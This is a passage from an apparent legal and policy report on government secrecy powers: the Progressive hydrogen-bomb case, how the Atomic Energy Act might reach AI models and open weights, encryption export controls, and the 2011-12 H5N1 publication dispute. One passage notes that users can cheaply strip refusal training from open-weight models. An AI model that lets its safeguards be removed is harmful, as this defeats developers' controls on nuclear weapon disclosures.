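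The Federation of American Scientists had urged the two sides to settle out of court and warned that similar conflicts could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA. Warren tried to avoid a ruling by offering the two sides a panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge to mediate over the proposed cuts. He gave them until two o'clock that afternoon to accept. When they did not both agree, he issued the injunction the same day.

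### How the case ended

The magazine soon had new evidence that the information was already public. The government had mistakenly declassified two weapons reports, and for several years anyone could read them at the Los Alamos laboratory's library. Both sides agreed that one of the reports revealed the ideas the government had called the essential secret of the hydrogen bomb. Newspaper and magazine articles published that spring also discussed some of these ideas.

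In June Warren refused to lift the injunction. He decided that releasing the library reports by mistake had not legally put them "in the public domain". The government had removed them when it discovered the error, and he could not tell whether foreign agents had read them first. He thought the press articles were speculative and vague, while Morland's was accurate, detailed and complete. He relied on an earlier appeals court ruling that readers discount rumours in print but believe an official who confirms them.

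This is a narrow idea of what is public. A foreign government interested in the hydrogen bomb would have cared whether it could read the reports, not whether an official had meant to release them. Warren's point about accuracy is stronger, because guesses are less useful than a correct account if the reader can't tell which are right.

The magazine appealed and asked for an early hearing. A judge of the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Wisconsin, refused part of that request on 21 June. A Supreme Court opinion reproduced by Leagle (1979) gives the hearing date as 10 September. Before the appeals court could rule, essentially the same information appeared in print elsewhere and the government dropped the case. The Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979). The Progressive ran Morland's article as its November cover story.

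A final settlement in September 1980 released about 95 percent of the previously secret court papers, and Warren announced that the government would not prosecute anyone under the Act over the case. The defendants had to pay their own legal costs of about $250,000, and Warren refused to remove his orders from the record.

The only decision on the merits came from one trial judge, at a preliminary stage, and other courts do not have to follow it. Warren held that printing something in a magazine counts as communicating it, that the Act was neither too vague nor too broad as applied to this article, and that the First Amendment allowed the injunction. He never mentioned the born secret reading by name, although the House committee thought he had arguably accepted it. Because he found that the article contained unpublished ideas, he did not have to decide whether the government can silence someone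 who only repeats what is already in print.

The House committee also reserved judgment on the magazine's case and on the government's power over privately produced information, because it had not received the newly released court papers by its deadline. It had studied the Act for nine months as part of its 1980 inquiry into government control of private ideas, and it published the history and the arguments.

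### Laser enrichment

Under a 1998 Energy Department procedure, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can decide that privately produced information is Restricted Data, and must do so personally and in writing. The Secretary first used the procedure on 26 June 2001, for certain private information about SILEX, a process that separates isotopes with lasers. Separating the isotopes of uranium, which are forms of the element with different atomic weights, can produce reactor fuel or material for a bomb.

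This procedure fits poorly with the born secret reading. If information becomes Restricted Data as soon as someone produces it, the Secretary's signature should make no difference. Quist raises a similar problem with another part of the 1998 rules, under which officials are not to classify information when they have significant doubt about the need. He questions whether the Act leaves them that choice.

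The written decision is still useful to a private researcher because it answers part of the magazine's complaint about vagueness. A company that receives one knows it must keep quiet, but one that hasn't is less sure of its obligations, because a department's rules can't narrow a statute.

### The Act applied to AI models

Zhang and Henderson argue that a chatbot may well communicate Restricted Data if it answers a user's question with a correct and detailed nuclear weapon design pieced together from published papers. It would not matter that every source was public, because the government made the same argument about Morland's article. They add that the Energy Secretary or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer to examine its model's outputs.

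The government would also have to show that the developer at least had "reason to believe" that the data would injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Zhang and Henderson think this might be easy, because Warren seemed to assume it once he had found the article harmful. Developers have also warned publicly about such risks. Anthropic, for example, wrote in October 2024 that AI models were getting closer to posing real chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers.

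Such a general warning is weaker evidence than the government had in 1979. Energy Department officials had told the magazine's editors, by telephone and then in person, that printing this particular article would help other nations build hydrogen bombs. A developer that worries about future models in general has received no such notice about a specific file, but officials could easily give that notice by writing to the developer before a release.

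With a hosted model, the government would most likely target individual answers. The developer can screen the model's outputs and block anything about weapon design. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if this works, the model itself might not be born secret, only the outputs that contain the secret. The government could then demand better filters and leave the rest of the service running.

Zhang and Henderson argue that if the public can retrieve nuclear secrets from an open-weight model, the model, or at least the weights responsible, may be born secret from the moment training put the information there. The Act gives this some support because it covers any document, instrument or information "involving or incorporating Restricted Data", which could include a file that nobody can read directly. The developer couldn't rely on having trained the model to refuse to reveal the secrets, since users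 can cheaply remove the refusals.

On this reading, problems would begin before release. A company's engineers may have no security clearances, so it could unknowingly be holding a secret file that they were not allowed to share, or perhaps even to keep.

The Attorney General could also try to stop the upload, even if there were no patent application, government contract or foreign recipient. But the order would have to be much broader than Warren's. He stressed that the government wanted to remove only certain technical passages, and that Morland could make his political argument without them. Weights can't be cut this way, so an injunction would block the whole model, including its harmless uses. A court that weighed the injunction as Warren did would find much greater harm to the developer than he found to the magazine.

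The Act's main limit is that it covers only nuclear information, not dangerous capabilities in general. The government could not use it against a model that can break into computer networks or explain how to alter a virus, however much harm the model could do, unless the model also contained nuclear secrets.

Even a model that could design a nuclear weapon might not contain Restricted Data. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources. According to Zhang and Henderson, the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. But the secret was the paper, not Phillips, who could presumably have written it again. A model that works out a design only when someone asks is arguably more like Phillips than his paper. An obvious weakness of this comparison is that a model, unlike a person, can be downloaded. Zhang and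 Henderson treat AI systems that might reconstruct nuclear secrets through their own research as an unsettled case.

Warren's rulings suggest that training a model largely on public text would not be a complete defence. They also suggest that a model that repeats what many books already contain discloses little, and that the models most exposed to restriction would be those that reliably pick out the correct facts and combine them, as Morland did. Reliability matters because language models make mistakes. If a user can't tell a correct design from a wrong one, the model's answer resembles the speculative press articles that Warren dismissed.

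Private developers struggle to check whether an answer is correct, because the real designs are secret. The government knows the designs, but might confirm a secret by saying which answers are right. Zhang and Henderson want it to publish clear thresholds for when a model raises these questions, along with guidance on testing. They worry most about smaller developers, who may not have the informal government contacts that large laboratories do.

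They also doubt that restricting information is the right approach. If ordinary people can use AI models to reconstruct nuclear secrets, they write, governance should perhaps focus on later steps, which for a nuclear weapon could include getting the material and building the device. Warren's own account of the industry needed to build a hydrogen bomb supports this, since a country that has read a design still has to build the factories.

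Finally, officials can seek an injunction only if they know about a release beforehand. In 1979 they had nine days to prepare their lawsuit because Day had sent them the manuscript. If a developer uploads its weights without telling anyone, the government can still prosecute, but an injunction will not recover copies that others have already downloaded.

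## Cryptography research and encryption software, 1977 to 2000

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. It wanted to keep encryption research inside the government because published work could help other countries build codes the NSA couldn't break, or could expose weaknesses in the codes Americans used.

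Codes also stay in use for a long time. In *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, Wallerstein (1982) noted that the agency was working on equipment that would last until 2030, and that some machines from soon after the Second World War were still running.

The government's near-monopoly on cryptography ended in 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography. The House Committee on Government Operations compared such a system to a mailbox with two combinations. The owner tells everyone the combination for putting messages in and keeps secret the one for taking them out. Strangers can therefore communicate secretly without first meeting to agree on a key.

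Congress had never passed a cryptography law like the Atomic Energy Act. The criminal statute on codes protected only information that the government had already classified, and the House committee found no evidence that private ideas about cryptography were "born classified". The NSA had to rely on export rules, patent law, research grants and persuasion to influence private researchers.

### The 1977 letter

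The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) require a licence to export anything on the Munitions List, a catalogue of military goods that then included encryption devices. The rules also cover "technical data" about those goods, and sharing such data with a foreigner can count as exporting it. Read broadly, the rules required a professor to get a licence before giving a talk on encryption to an audience that included foreigners.

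Joseph Meyer made this argument in July 1977 in a letter to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society that was about to hold a symposium with several papers on cryptography. He warned that the speakers and the society could face prosecution. Meyer wrote as a member of the society and gave only his home address, but he worked for the NSA.

The speakers included Hellman's group, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The group consulted Stanford's lawyers and went ahead. Professors presented some of their students' papers so that the universities would support the presenters if the government prosecuted. The government took no action, and a Senate committee later found that Meyer had written on his own initiative.

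Two NSA officials had already made a similar claim to the National Science Foundation, which funds university research. On a visit in April 1977, they suggested that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over all cryptographic work. The foundation's staff replied that they had checked nearly two years earlier and that no such directive covered research. The officials said that they "would have to get a law passed".

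### Two secrecy orders

The NSA had a firmer legal basis for acting against patent applicants. George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, used National Science Foundation support to invent a cipher device that protected computers from intruders. A university-affiliated foundation applied for a patent on the device in October 1977. On 21 April 1978 Davida received a secrecy order, which the NSA had requested.

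He first heard about the order by telephone, while several students waiting to see him listened. He had already described the device in a grant proposal and in a technical report that his department's secretary may have sent to anyone who asked. The order required him to name the people he had sent the report to, and he worried that he might have to prove he hadn't leaked it.

The university's chancellor protested, newspapers across the country ran the story, and the Patent Office lifted the order on 15 June. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, called the order a bureaucratic error. A middle manager had asked for secrecy although the material had already appeared in the open literature. The applicants never used the formal procedure for challenging an order. Bremer (1978), in *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock*, credited the reversal to other action by the university's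 administration.

Carl Nicolai and his colleagues received their order at about the same time, for a voice scrambler they called the Phasorphone. Ordinary radios carry a voice on regular waves. According to Reason's *Data Privacy*, the inventors built on a proposal to use random-looking waves, so that only a listener with the same code, synchronised with the sender's, could recover the message. They designed the device for citizens' band and marine radio and thought they could adapt it for telephones. Time put its price at about $100, far below that of similar devices, and reported that the inventors had declined the NSA's offers of research contracts and consulting work.

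The agency was divided over the scrambler. A reader comment on Schneier (2021), *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s*, quotes what appears to be an official history of the dispute. Neither the research directorate nor the directorate that protected American communications wanted a secrecy order. Howard Rosenblum, a senior official, said the inventors had made sophisticated use of well-known techniques and that it was "too late to try to close the door". The operations directorate disagreed. Inman approved the order because, he told the journal *Science*, the agency should "err on the side of national security" when uncertain.

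Nicolai publicly accused the NSA of trying to limit Americans' privacy, and on 11 October the Patent Office lifted the order. The inventors received their patent in February 1980. Inman complained that the dispute had given them free advertising, since customers would assume that anything the NSA wanted to suppress worked well.

Inman then required a board of senior employees to agree before the agency requested another order. He told the House committee in 1980 that the NSA had only seven orders left in force, six of them on inventions from the 1930s. He also said Davida would have faced no order if he had published in a journal instead of seeking a patent. The Invention Secrecy Act has the same gap for a developer who releases model weights without applying for a patent.

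### The Justice Department's opinion

The White House science adviser, Frank Press, asked the Justice Department whether the government could lawfully use the arms export rules against private cryptographers. On 11 May 1978, the department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the rules were unconstitutional insofar as they imposed a prior restraint on ideas that private scientists and mathematicians developed.

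The lawyers objected that the rules could apply to almost anyone who discussed technical data where a foreigner might hear it, but they did not think all advance review was unlawful. As the Justice Department's *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1981) later summarised the opinion, a licensing system for cryptographic information might be lawful if the standards for refusing a licence were precise enough to prevent arbitrary decisions and the government had to obtain prompt court review of every refusal.

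Inman disagreed with the opinion, and the administration did not publish it. The House committee first made it public in 1980. The opinion did not bind courts, but it made a prosecution harder to justify.

In 1978 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the export rules in a case with very different facts. The State Department had refused Edler Industries, an aerospace company, a licence to give technical help to a French firm, and Edler gave the help anyway. The court held that the government could require a licence for such help, but it read the rules narrowly. The technical data had to relate significantly and directly to an item on the Munitions List. If the data also had peaceful uses, the exporter had to know, or have reason to know, that the recipient intended the prohibited use.

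In 1981 the Justice Department explained the difference between Edler's conduct and ordinary publication. Someone who agrees to help rob a bank can't claim free speech protection for telling the robbers how to open the safe, because the advice is part of the crime. By the same reasoning, the government may require a licence from an exporter who agrees to help a foreign company build weapons. It may also require one for technical data that an exporter sends out to promote arms sales. But a licence requirement is presumptively unconstitutional when someone has no connection to any foreign enterprise and merely has reason to believe that a person abroad may use the information.

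The last situation resembles a developer posting a file for anyone to download. The analogy helps the developer only if the file counts as speech, a question the department did not have to consider.

### Voluntary review of research papers

Inman thought the existing powers were too weak. He told *Science* in October 1978 that he would like authority similar to that in the Atomic Energy Act. In a speech three months later he proposed limiting such a power to a central core of critical information, requiring the government to get a court's approval for each restriction, and compensating anyone who lost money. He said he could not describe the dangers in more detail without revealing secrets.

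The NSA also tried to fund cryptography research. In 1980 it told the National Science Foundation that it wanted to pay for work by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of the public-key system RSA. Adleman objected because he had applied to a civilian agency and feared that the NSA might cut off his money if he refused to let it classify his results. The foundation eventually funded him itself, on the condition that he report potentially classifiable results and delay publication for up to 60 days while officials reviewed them.

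Davida's secrecy order and Inman's call for a dialogue with academics had already led the American Council on Education, an association of universities, to set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, which first met in March 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They did not seek security clearances, so they could not see the agency's evidence. They still voted seven to one to consider restraints on publication, but put off deciding whether restraints were desirable.

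The group rejected a compulsory system, partly because it could not judge how much secrecy the country needed. It recommended a voluntary one, which began as a trial. Authors could send a manuscript to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal. The agency would return it promptly with any requests for changes, cuts or delay, and would explain those requests as far as it could. An author who disagreed could ask a five-member committee for a second opinion. The NSA's director chose two of the members and the president's science adviser chose three. Authors and journals remained free to ignore the result.

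By 1982 the agency had handled about 46 papers this way, in a field that published fewer than 100 a year. It found national security problems in two, and in both cases the authors and the agency reached an agreement. That is considerable use for a system with no penalties, but these figures don't show how many authors did not submit sensitive papers.

Davida was the only member to dissent. He argued that basic research and practical applications were too hard to separate, and he feared a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one. At the House hearings he had pointed out that, with cheap microprocessors, an engineer could turn an abstract idea into an encryption machine overnight.

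The NSA also complained that, because journals and the agency reviewed papers at the same time, a "blockbuster" discovery might be published before officials noticed it. Wallerstein doubted that other fields could easily copy the arrangement, because cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew each other, and a government agency that understood the subject as well as they did.

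### Encryption software as a munition

By the 1990s the dispute had moved from research papers to programs that ordinary people could run. The State Department treated encryption software as a military article, like an encryption machine. The arms export rules exempted technical data already in the public domain, but the department did not extend this exemption to working software.

Companies could more easily get permission to export weak encryption. The strength of a well-designed system depends partly on the length of its key, which computers store as a string of ones and zeros. Each extra digit, or bit, doubles the number of keys that an attacker may have to try. From 1992 the government gave simplified treatment to many mass-market programs with 40-bit keys, which allowed about 1.1 trillion possibilities:

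2^40 ≈ 1.1 trillion keys

In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a message that used a 40-bit key in eight days by trying keys on borrowed computers. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possibilities, so the same search would have taken his computers more than 1,400 years. American companies could sell programs with 128-bit keys at home without a licence. Netscape offered Americans a version of its web browser with strong encryption and everyone else a version with weak encryption.

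In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program that gave anyone with a home computer strong encryption for email. He released it for free without asking for a licence. Other people put it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. In 1993 the US Customs Service began investigating whether he had illegally exported a munition.

Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging anyone or explaining why. They would have had to prove that Zimmermann was responsible for an export, but he had given the program to people in the United States, and others had passed on copies. The three-year investigation put him at serious personal risk but did not stop the program from spreading.

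### The book and the disk

Phil Karn, an engineer in California, tested the export rules with Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook that included printed source code for several encryption methods. In 1994 the State Department told Karn that he could export the book without a licence. He then asked about a disk containing the same code, and the department said he would need a licence for it.

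The State Department said it was regulating a product that "can perform cryptographic functions", not the ideas the disk might express. A computer could use the code on the disk almost at once, while someone with the book would first have to type or scan the code. This difference was real but small for a foreign government, which could hire people to do the typing. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of printed pages of PGP's code and put a working program online.

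Karn sued, and Judge Charles Richey ruled against him in March 1996. Richey assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment protected the code. But he found that the government was regulating what the disk did, regardless of any ideas in it, so he applied a more lenient test than the one for censorship. Under this test, a rule can stand if it serves an important government interest unrelated to suppressing speech and restricts speech no more than necessary. Richey also held that the arms export statute barred him from reviewing the decision to put the disk on the Munitions List.

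While Karn appealed, the government moved encryption software to the Commerce Department's rules, which did not bar judicial review in the same way. In January 1997 the appeals court sent the case back for the trial court to consider whether controlling the disk was rational, but it did not reverse Richey's ruling. The government argued in a filing in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that courts still could not review this question. In 2000 new rules removed the licence requirement for publishing code like Karn's, and the appeals court never ruled on his First Amendment argument.

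### Bernstein and Junger

Daniel Bernstein had more success in California. As a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, he wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code and discuss it with other researchers. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995.

Judge Marilyn Hall Patel first ruled that source code was speech. She reasoned that people use programming languages to communicate, like other languages, and that a computer's ability to follow the instructions did not change this. In December 1996 she held that the licensing requirements for encryption software were an unlawful prior restraint. She also found the exemption for academic material too vague, but rejected Bernstein's claim that the whole system was overbroad. In August 1997 she struck down the Commerce Department's new rules, which were similar. Middle Tennessee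 State University's First Amendment encyclopedia calls that ruling the leading case on free speech and encryption.

A Ninth Circuit panel agreed by two votes to one in May 1999. Judge Fletcher objected that the rules required scientists to get permission before publishing, gave officials "boundless discretion", and lacked adequate procedural safeguards. She stressed that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. She did not decide whether object code, which a computer runs directly, has the same protection as source code. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a tool for controlling a computer.

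In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew Fletcher's opinion so that a larger group of judges could hear the appeal. The export rules changed before those judges heard it, and the case returned to Patel. She dismissed the case in 2003, after the government said it would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein's work.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed chapter containing code but would need a licence to post most of the programs. In 1998 a federal judge ruled for the government, reasoning that exporting source code was usually more like exporting a device than expressing an idea.

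The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Ohio, reversed him in April 2000. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas. It compared the code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians can. But the court said that the code's function still mattered and that judges should apply the lenient test Richey had used. It sent the case back for the trial judge to consider the new export rules, and no court went on to decide whether those rules passed the test.

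Neither appeals court left a lasting ruling that encryption export licences were unconstitutional. The Sixth Circuit's holding that source code is speech survived, as did its warning that the government may regulate what the code does. It remained unclear how that warning affected other kinds of digital files, and a court returned to the question in a 2026 ruling on functional code.

### The rules of 1996 and 2000

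In late 1996, President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use items. The change made it easier for companies to export 56-bit encryption if they promised to develop systems that let officials recover users' keys. Strong encryption software still needed a licence. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) exclude other published software from control, but Commerce did not extend that exclusion to encryption software, although printed code could still be exported freely.

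Under the 1996 rules, posting encryption software on an internet site where foreigners could download it also counted as an export, unless the person who posted it took precautions against transfers abroad. The government therefore didn't need to identify a foreign recipient. This is an important precedent for model weights because it shows that officials can write export rules to cover online publication, though Bernstein's case shows that such rules are vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge.

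In January 2000 the Commerce Department let people post encryption source code without a licence if the code was publicly available and they sent the department the web address or a copy by the time they posted it. Posting the code did not count as knowingly exporting it to an embargoed country, even though someone there might download it. Companies could also sell retail encryption products with keys of any length to most of the world after a single government review.

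The notification rule let authors publish as soon as they had emailed the government, whereas a licensing rule would have made them wait for permission that officials could refuse. The government still learned what was available but gave up the power to stop its publication. Since 2021, people who publish code have had to send this notice only for non-standard cryptography, meaning methods that no recognised standards body has adopted or published.

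### Why the controls gave way

The timing suggests that pressure from the lawsuits mattered. The White House announced its plan to relax the rules in September 1999, four months after Fletcher's ruling. The relaxed rules also let people publish source code without a licence, as Bernstein and Junger had asked. But the government might have won the rehearing, and the lawsuits can't explain why it also freed commercial products, most of which contained object code that no appeals court had protected.

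Foreign encryption products made the American export controls less useful. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 such products from 35 countries outside the United States. A buyer in Germany who couldn't get strong American software could buy a local product or download PGP. Each new foreign product reduced what the government gained by refusing a licence, but American companies still lost the sale.

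Commercial demand was probably the main reason the government changed its policy. American exports of encryption devices were worth only $1.8 million in fiscal 1979, according to figures the House committee obtained, so controls cost industry little. By the late 1990s browsers, banks and online shops all needed encryption, and software companies lobbied for larger foreign markets. National security had also become a reason to allow strong encryption, as well as a reason for secrecy. Wallerstein had noted in 1982 that foreign agents might manipulate financial data and that strong encryption in business would help prevent it.

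These pressures reinforced one another. Companies could cite foreign competitors as proof that the controls had failed, and the lawsuits made the strictest rules risky to keep. Without the commercial demand, the government might have stopped restricting academic source code but kept control of products.

The controls kept ideas secret only briefly, if at all. The 1977 symposium went ahead, Davida's secrecy order lasted 55 days, and Nicolai's lasted almost six months. Secrecy inside government lasted longer but did not stop outsiders from making the same discoveries. Researchers at Britain's code-breaking agency, GCHQ, had worked out the main public-key methods by 1974, and the agency kept them secret until 1997. Academics independently discovered equivalent methods and published them in 1976 and 1977.

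Export controls were better at delaying the spread of convenient products. For most of the 1990s, many foreigners used weak encryption because it came with their software. This may have given the NSA several years of easier interception, though the public can't check how much intelligence it gained. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still make many browsers and websites use the old export-grade encryption, which put Americans at risk as well.

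### Encryption code and model weights

Like encryption software, model weights are easy to copy and post, and impossible to recall. Both also perform a function when a computer uses them, so the government can argue that it is regulating that function rather than an idea. The differences between weights and encryption software affect both the legal argument and how likely a control is to work.

One person can write strong encryption software, as Bernstein did when he was a student, and a competent programmer can implement a published method in a few pages of code. Training a leading AI model takes large numbers of specialised chips and can cost many millions of dollars. A rule against releasing weights could therefore delay foreigners more than the encryption rules did, because reading about a model does not let them rebuild it. The rule would delay them less if a foreign developer released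 a similar model or if training became cheaper.

The small number of developers also makes enforcement easier. Officials couldn't watch every mathematician and programmer, but they can identify the few companies able to train the largest models. Voluntary review might suit such a small group, as it did the few dozen cryptographers of 1980. But the NSA knew cryptography at least as well as the people whose papers it read, and an agency reviewing weights would need comparable expertise in AI. Once a model's weights are public, officials would have more people to watch, because many more can afford to modify a model than to train one.

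Weights are much harder than source code to defend as speech under the reasoning in Bernstein and Junger. Both appeals courts relied on the fact that programmers write source code for other programmers to read. Nobody writes a model's weights by hand, and a researcher can't learn much by reading them. In this respect they are closer to object code, whose status Fletcher left undecided. A developer could answer that researchers study weights with software and exchange them to test scientific ideas, but a court would have to extend the earlier reasoning to accept this.

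Karn's distinction between a book and a disk would offer little help with model weights. Volunteers could print PGP's source code and scan it back in, but a large model's weights would fill far too many pages.

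## The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

In 2011 US officials wanted two research teams to leave out some of the contents of papers they had submitted for publication on H5N1, a bird flu virus. Congress had passed no secrecy law for biology, and although the government had helped pay for the research, it had no clear power to stop its publication.

H5N1 rarely infected people, but about 60 percent of those known to have caught it had died. It did not spread easily from person to person, and scientists did not know whether it ever could. Ron Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin each reported that altered forms of the virus could spread between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for humans. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. Both had funding from the National Institutes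 of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research.

The findings were a warning to health officials that a pandemic could begin this way in nature, but the details might also help someone start one on purpose.

### A request to two journals

The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of independent experts, to review both papers. The board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It also wanted the authors to explain the public health benefits and their safety precautions more fully. According to CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*, people involved called the recommendation a first.

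The board could only advise. The Department of Health and Human Services agreed with it and sent the authors and editors recommendations, which NIH described as "non-binding" in a statement of 20 December 2011. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints this statement and others from the dispute.

The government made a request because none of its secrecy powers fitted the papers. They were journal manuscripts, not patent applications, and did not concern nuclear energy. American export rules on biological information exclude published information and fundamental research (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025, *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*). Officials might have tried to classify the work, but it was far from clear that a research grant gave the government enough control over the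 results. Editors and peer reviewers had also already read both papers.

Even without a statute, the government could have asked a court for an injunction, as it did over the Pentagon Papers. But it would have had to argue that an unknown person might one day misuse the details, a harm much less certain and immediate than the kind Justices Stewart and Brennan required in 1971.

Both journals voluntarily delayed publication. They would consider cuts only if the missing details still reached the scientists who needed them, such as those watching for dangerous changes in wild viruses. The government said it was working on a way to give those scientists secure access.

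On 20 January 2012 the authors and other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in certain H5N1 transmission experiments. NIH and other US agencies that funded or carried out such work joined the pause. It affected new experiments and did not settle what would happen to the two finished papers.

In February the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva, including some of the researchers and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. Under tight security, they read the papers in full and in shortened form. They concluded that publishing the shortened versions wasn't workable. Nobody had a system for sending the details to laboratories around the world while keeping them confidential, and building one would involve the laws of many countries. Some participants added that experts could work out the removed details, because the methods were not new.

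If those participants were right, the cuts would mainly have hindered readers with less training. A capable foreign laboratory could have filled the gaps, much as foreign governments could type in the encryption code printed in Schneier's textbook. The group preferred full publication for public health reasons, but only after a safety review and an effort to explain the research to the public. It also asked the researchers to extend their pause.

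### The board's second vote

The authors revised their papers, and the board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012. This time its members questioned the authors and heard from flu experts, foreign health officials and journal editors. They also saw unpublished data on the virus's spread and received a classified security briefing. The board voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific corrections.

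NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides. The board started from a presumption of openness. It would support a restriction only if someone could directly misuse the information to create a "significant and near-term risk", or if the possible harm was too great for any benefit to justify. The majority thought the revised papers met neither condition. They also thought the data could help health officials monitor the virus and choose vaccines, and worried that other countries would cooperate less with the United States if it seemed to be hiding useful health information.

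The six dissenters believed that Fouchier's revised paper would directly help someone misuse the research in the near term. They also doubted its benefits, because the virus might change differently in nature than it had in the laboratory, and watching for the published changes could distract from more important ones. They added that existing monitoring was too slow to catch a highly transmissible flu virus before it spread.

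Both sides had read the same paper and heard the same briefing, and three changed votes would have produced a tie. The split shows how hard this kind of risk is to judge, even for specialists with access to secret information. The public had less information because some of the evidence behind the reversal was secret.

The members did agree on the need for a way to share sensitive findings with selected scientists. Without one, they had to choose between giving the details to everyone and withholding them from the people who could use them to protect the public.

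On 20 April NIH's director, Francis Collins, announced that he and the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, agreed with the board. They told the journals that both papers should appear in full, The Scientist reported. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier also had to deal with his own government. He had announced his results at a conference in Malta, and the debate that followed in the United States surprised Dutch officials. According to slides published by UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office, the officials saw an export licence as their only available instrument.

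The Dutch government relied on the European Union's regulation on dual-use exports, which requires a licence to send certain technology outside the EU. "Technology" includes both equipment and information about listed pathogens. Because *Science* is an American journal, the government treated sending it the manuscript as an export. No European government had done this with a journal article before.

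The regulation has exceptions for basic scientific research and for information already in the public domain. Fouchier could argue that he was studying how flu viruses change, which is a basic question in biology. The government could answer that his project had a specific practical goal. The public-domain exception was an awkward fit for new findings, because if it covers only what has already been published, it doesn't protect a scientist who wants to publish something for the first time.

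Fouchier at first refused to apply for the licence. He risked up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000, according to The Trench, a website on biological and chemical weapons. He then applied under protest, and the government granted it in April 2012.

Erasmus went to court even though it had the licence. DutchNews.nl's *Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit* (2013) reported that Erasmus said a principle of scientific research was at stake. On 20 September 2013 a court in Haarlem ruled for the government. To do so, the judges had to find that neither exception covered the work. CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* noted that, under the ruling, Dutch scientists with similar H5N1 papers would also have needed a permit.

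An appeals court in Amsterdam annulled the 2013 ruling in the summer of 2015, but did not accept Fouchier's argument. It held that the lower court should not have decided the case, because Erasmus had applied for a licence and received it. The regulation remained unchanged, and the Dutch courts had not settled whether a scientist needs a licence to submit a paper abroad.

As a result, the next scientist who gets a licence may have nothing left to challenge, while one who refuses to apply risks prosecution. The Damnjanovics' constitutional challenge to American patent secrecy failed in a similar way.

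### Control through funding

The American government drew a different lesson from the dispute, which was that review should start before a manuscript is finished. By the time it is finished, several people have read it and the researchers have already done the dangerous work. The board had long argued that officials should look for problems early in a project. On the day the board's March meeting began, the government issued a policy for regular review of research on certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. The policy covered only research that the government funded or carried out.

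The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (2013) described stronger options for Congress, which could require federal review of worrying papers before publication or require researchers to hold a federal licence for such experiments. The service warned that these measures might reduce the number and quality of studies.

Officials kept adding to the funding rules. A 2014 policy gave universities their own oversight duties, and 2017 guidance covered research that might create pandemic viruses. In May 2024 the White House science office combined these rules into one policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

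The day before that date, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The order also called for an end to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a disease agent more harmful or more transmissible. NIH stopped accepting applications for such work two days later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). In September, Reason (2025) reported that the deadline had passed with no new policy. The White House issued one on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

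The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and for life sciences research involving countries or institutions of concern. Its definition of dangerous gain-of-function research includes making a biological agent more transmissible or able to infect new hosts, if the work could also seriously harm society. Research like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's might therefore be ineligible for federal money today.

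A university virologist who seeks a federal grant for a project that might fall under the ban must state in writing whether it does, and an official at her university must certify the application. If the answer is uncertain and the funding agency is considering the project, she and a university committee prepare a full assessment of its risks and benefits. An independent federal panel reviews the assessment, normally within 90 days, and advises the agency. If the agency funds her and the work later appears to fall under the ban, she must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. A researcher or university that violates the rules can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for new life sciences funding for up to five years.

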